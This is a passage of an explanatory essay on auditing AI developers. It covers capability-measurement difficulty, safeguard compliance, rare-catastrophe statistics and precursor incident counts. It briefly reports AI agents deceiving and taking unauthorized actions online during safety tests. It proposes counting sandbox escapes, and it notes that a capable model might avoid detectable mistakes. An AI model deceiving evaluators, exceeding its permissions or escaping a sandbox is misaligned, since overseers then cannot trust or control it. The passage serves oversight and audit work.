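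AI capabilities are harder to measure when models can complete longer tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that the length of task models complete half the time is up to 27 hours of skilled human work and doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows 2.6-fold during a five-month audit. Human benchmarks for tasks this long also take a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempt 100 tasks of 27 hours, they will need 8,100 hours in total, or about four years of one person's full-time work.

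An auditor can avoid some of this measurement by checking how the developer responded to its uncertainty. If a company's policy requires strong safeguards whenever staff can't rule out a dangerous ability, the auditor can check compliance using only the test results the staff had, the date, and the safeguards they switched on. Judging whether those safeguards were strong enough for the model still requires someone to measure what the model can do.

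### Harms that have never happened

Chicago had hundreds of homicides a year, yet RAND researchers could not tell whether the risk list had saved anyone. The state AI laws mainly address catastrophes, which would be far rarer. If no AI model contributed to a catastrophe in three years, that record would be consistent with a true rate of one in a thousand years. It would also be barely consistent with a rate of one a year, since at that rate about 5 percent of three-year periods would pass without one.

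Auditors can count smaller events that could lead to a large one. The Hugging Face attack is one such smaller event. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes another, a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. An auditor could count sandbox escapes per thousand agent runs and record how many the staff noticed and how long that took. These numbers are large enough to rise and fall, so they could show whether a developer's controls are improving.

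Nobody knows how many escapes there are for each disaster, and a model capable of planning something serious might avoid the small mistakes that expose other models. The number of escapes found also depends on monitoring. A developer that monitors half as many of its agents will probably find about half as many escapes, so an auditor should ask for the share of runs monitored with every count of incidents.
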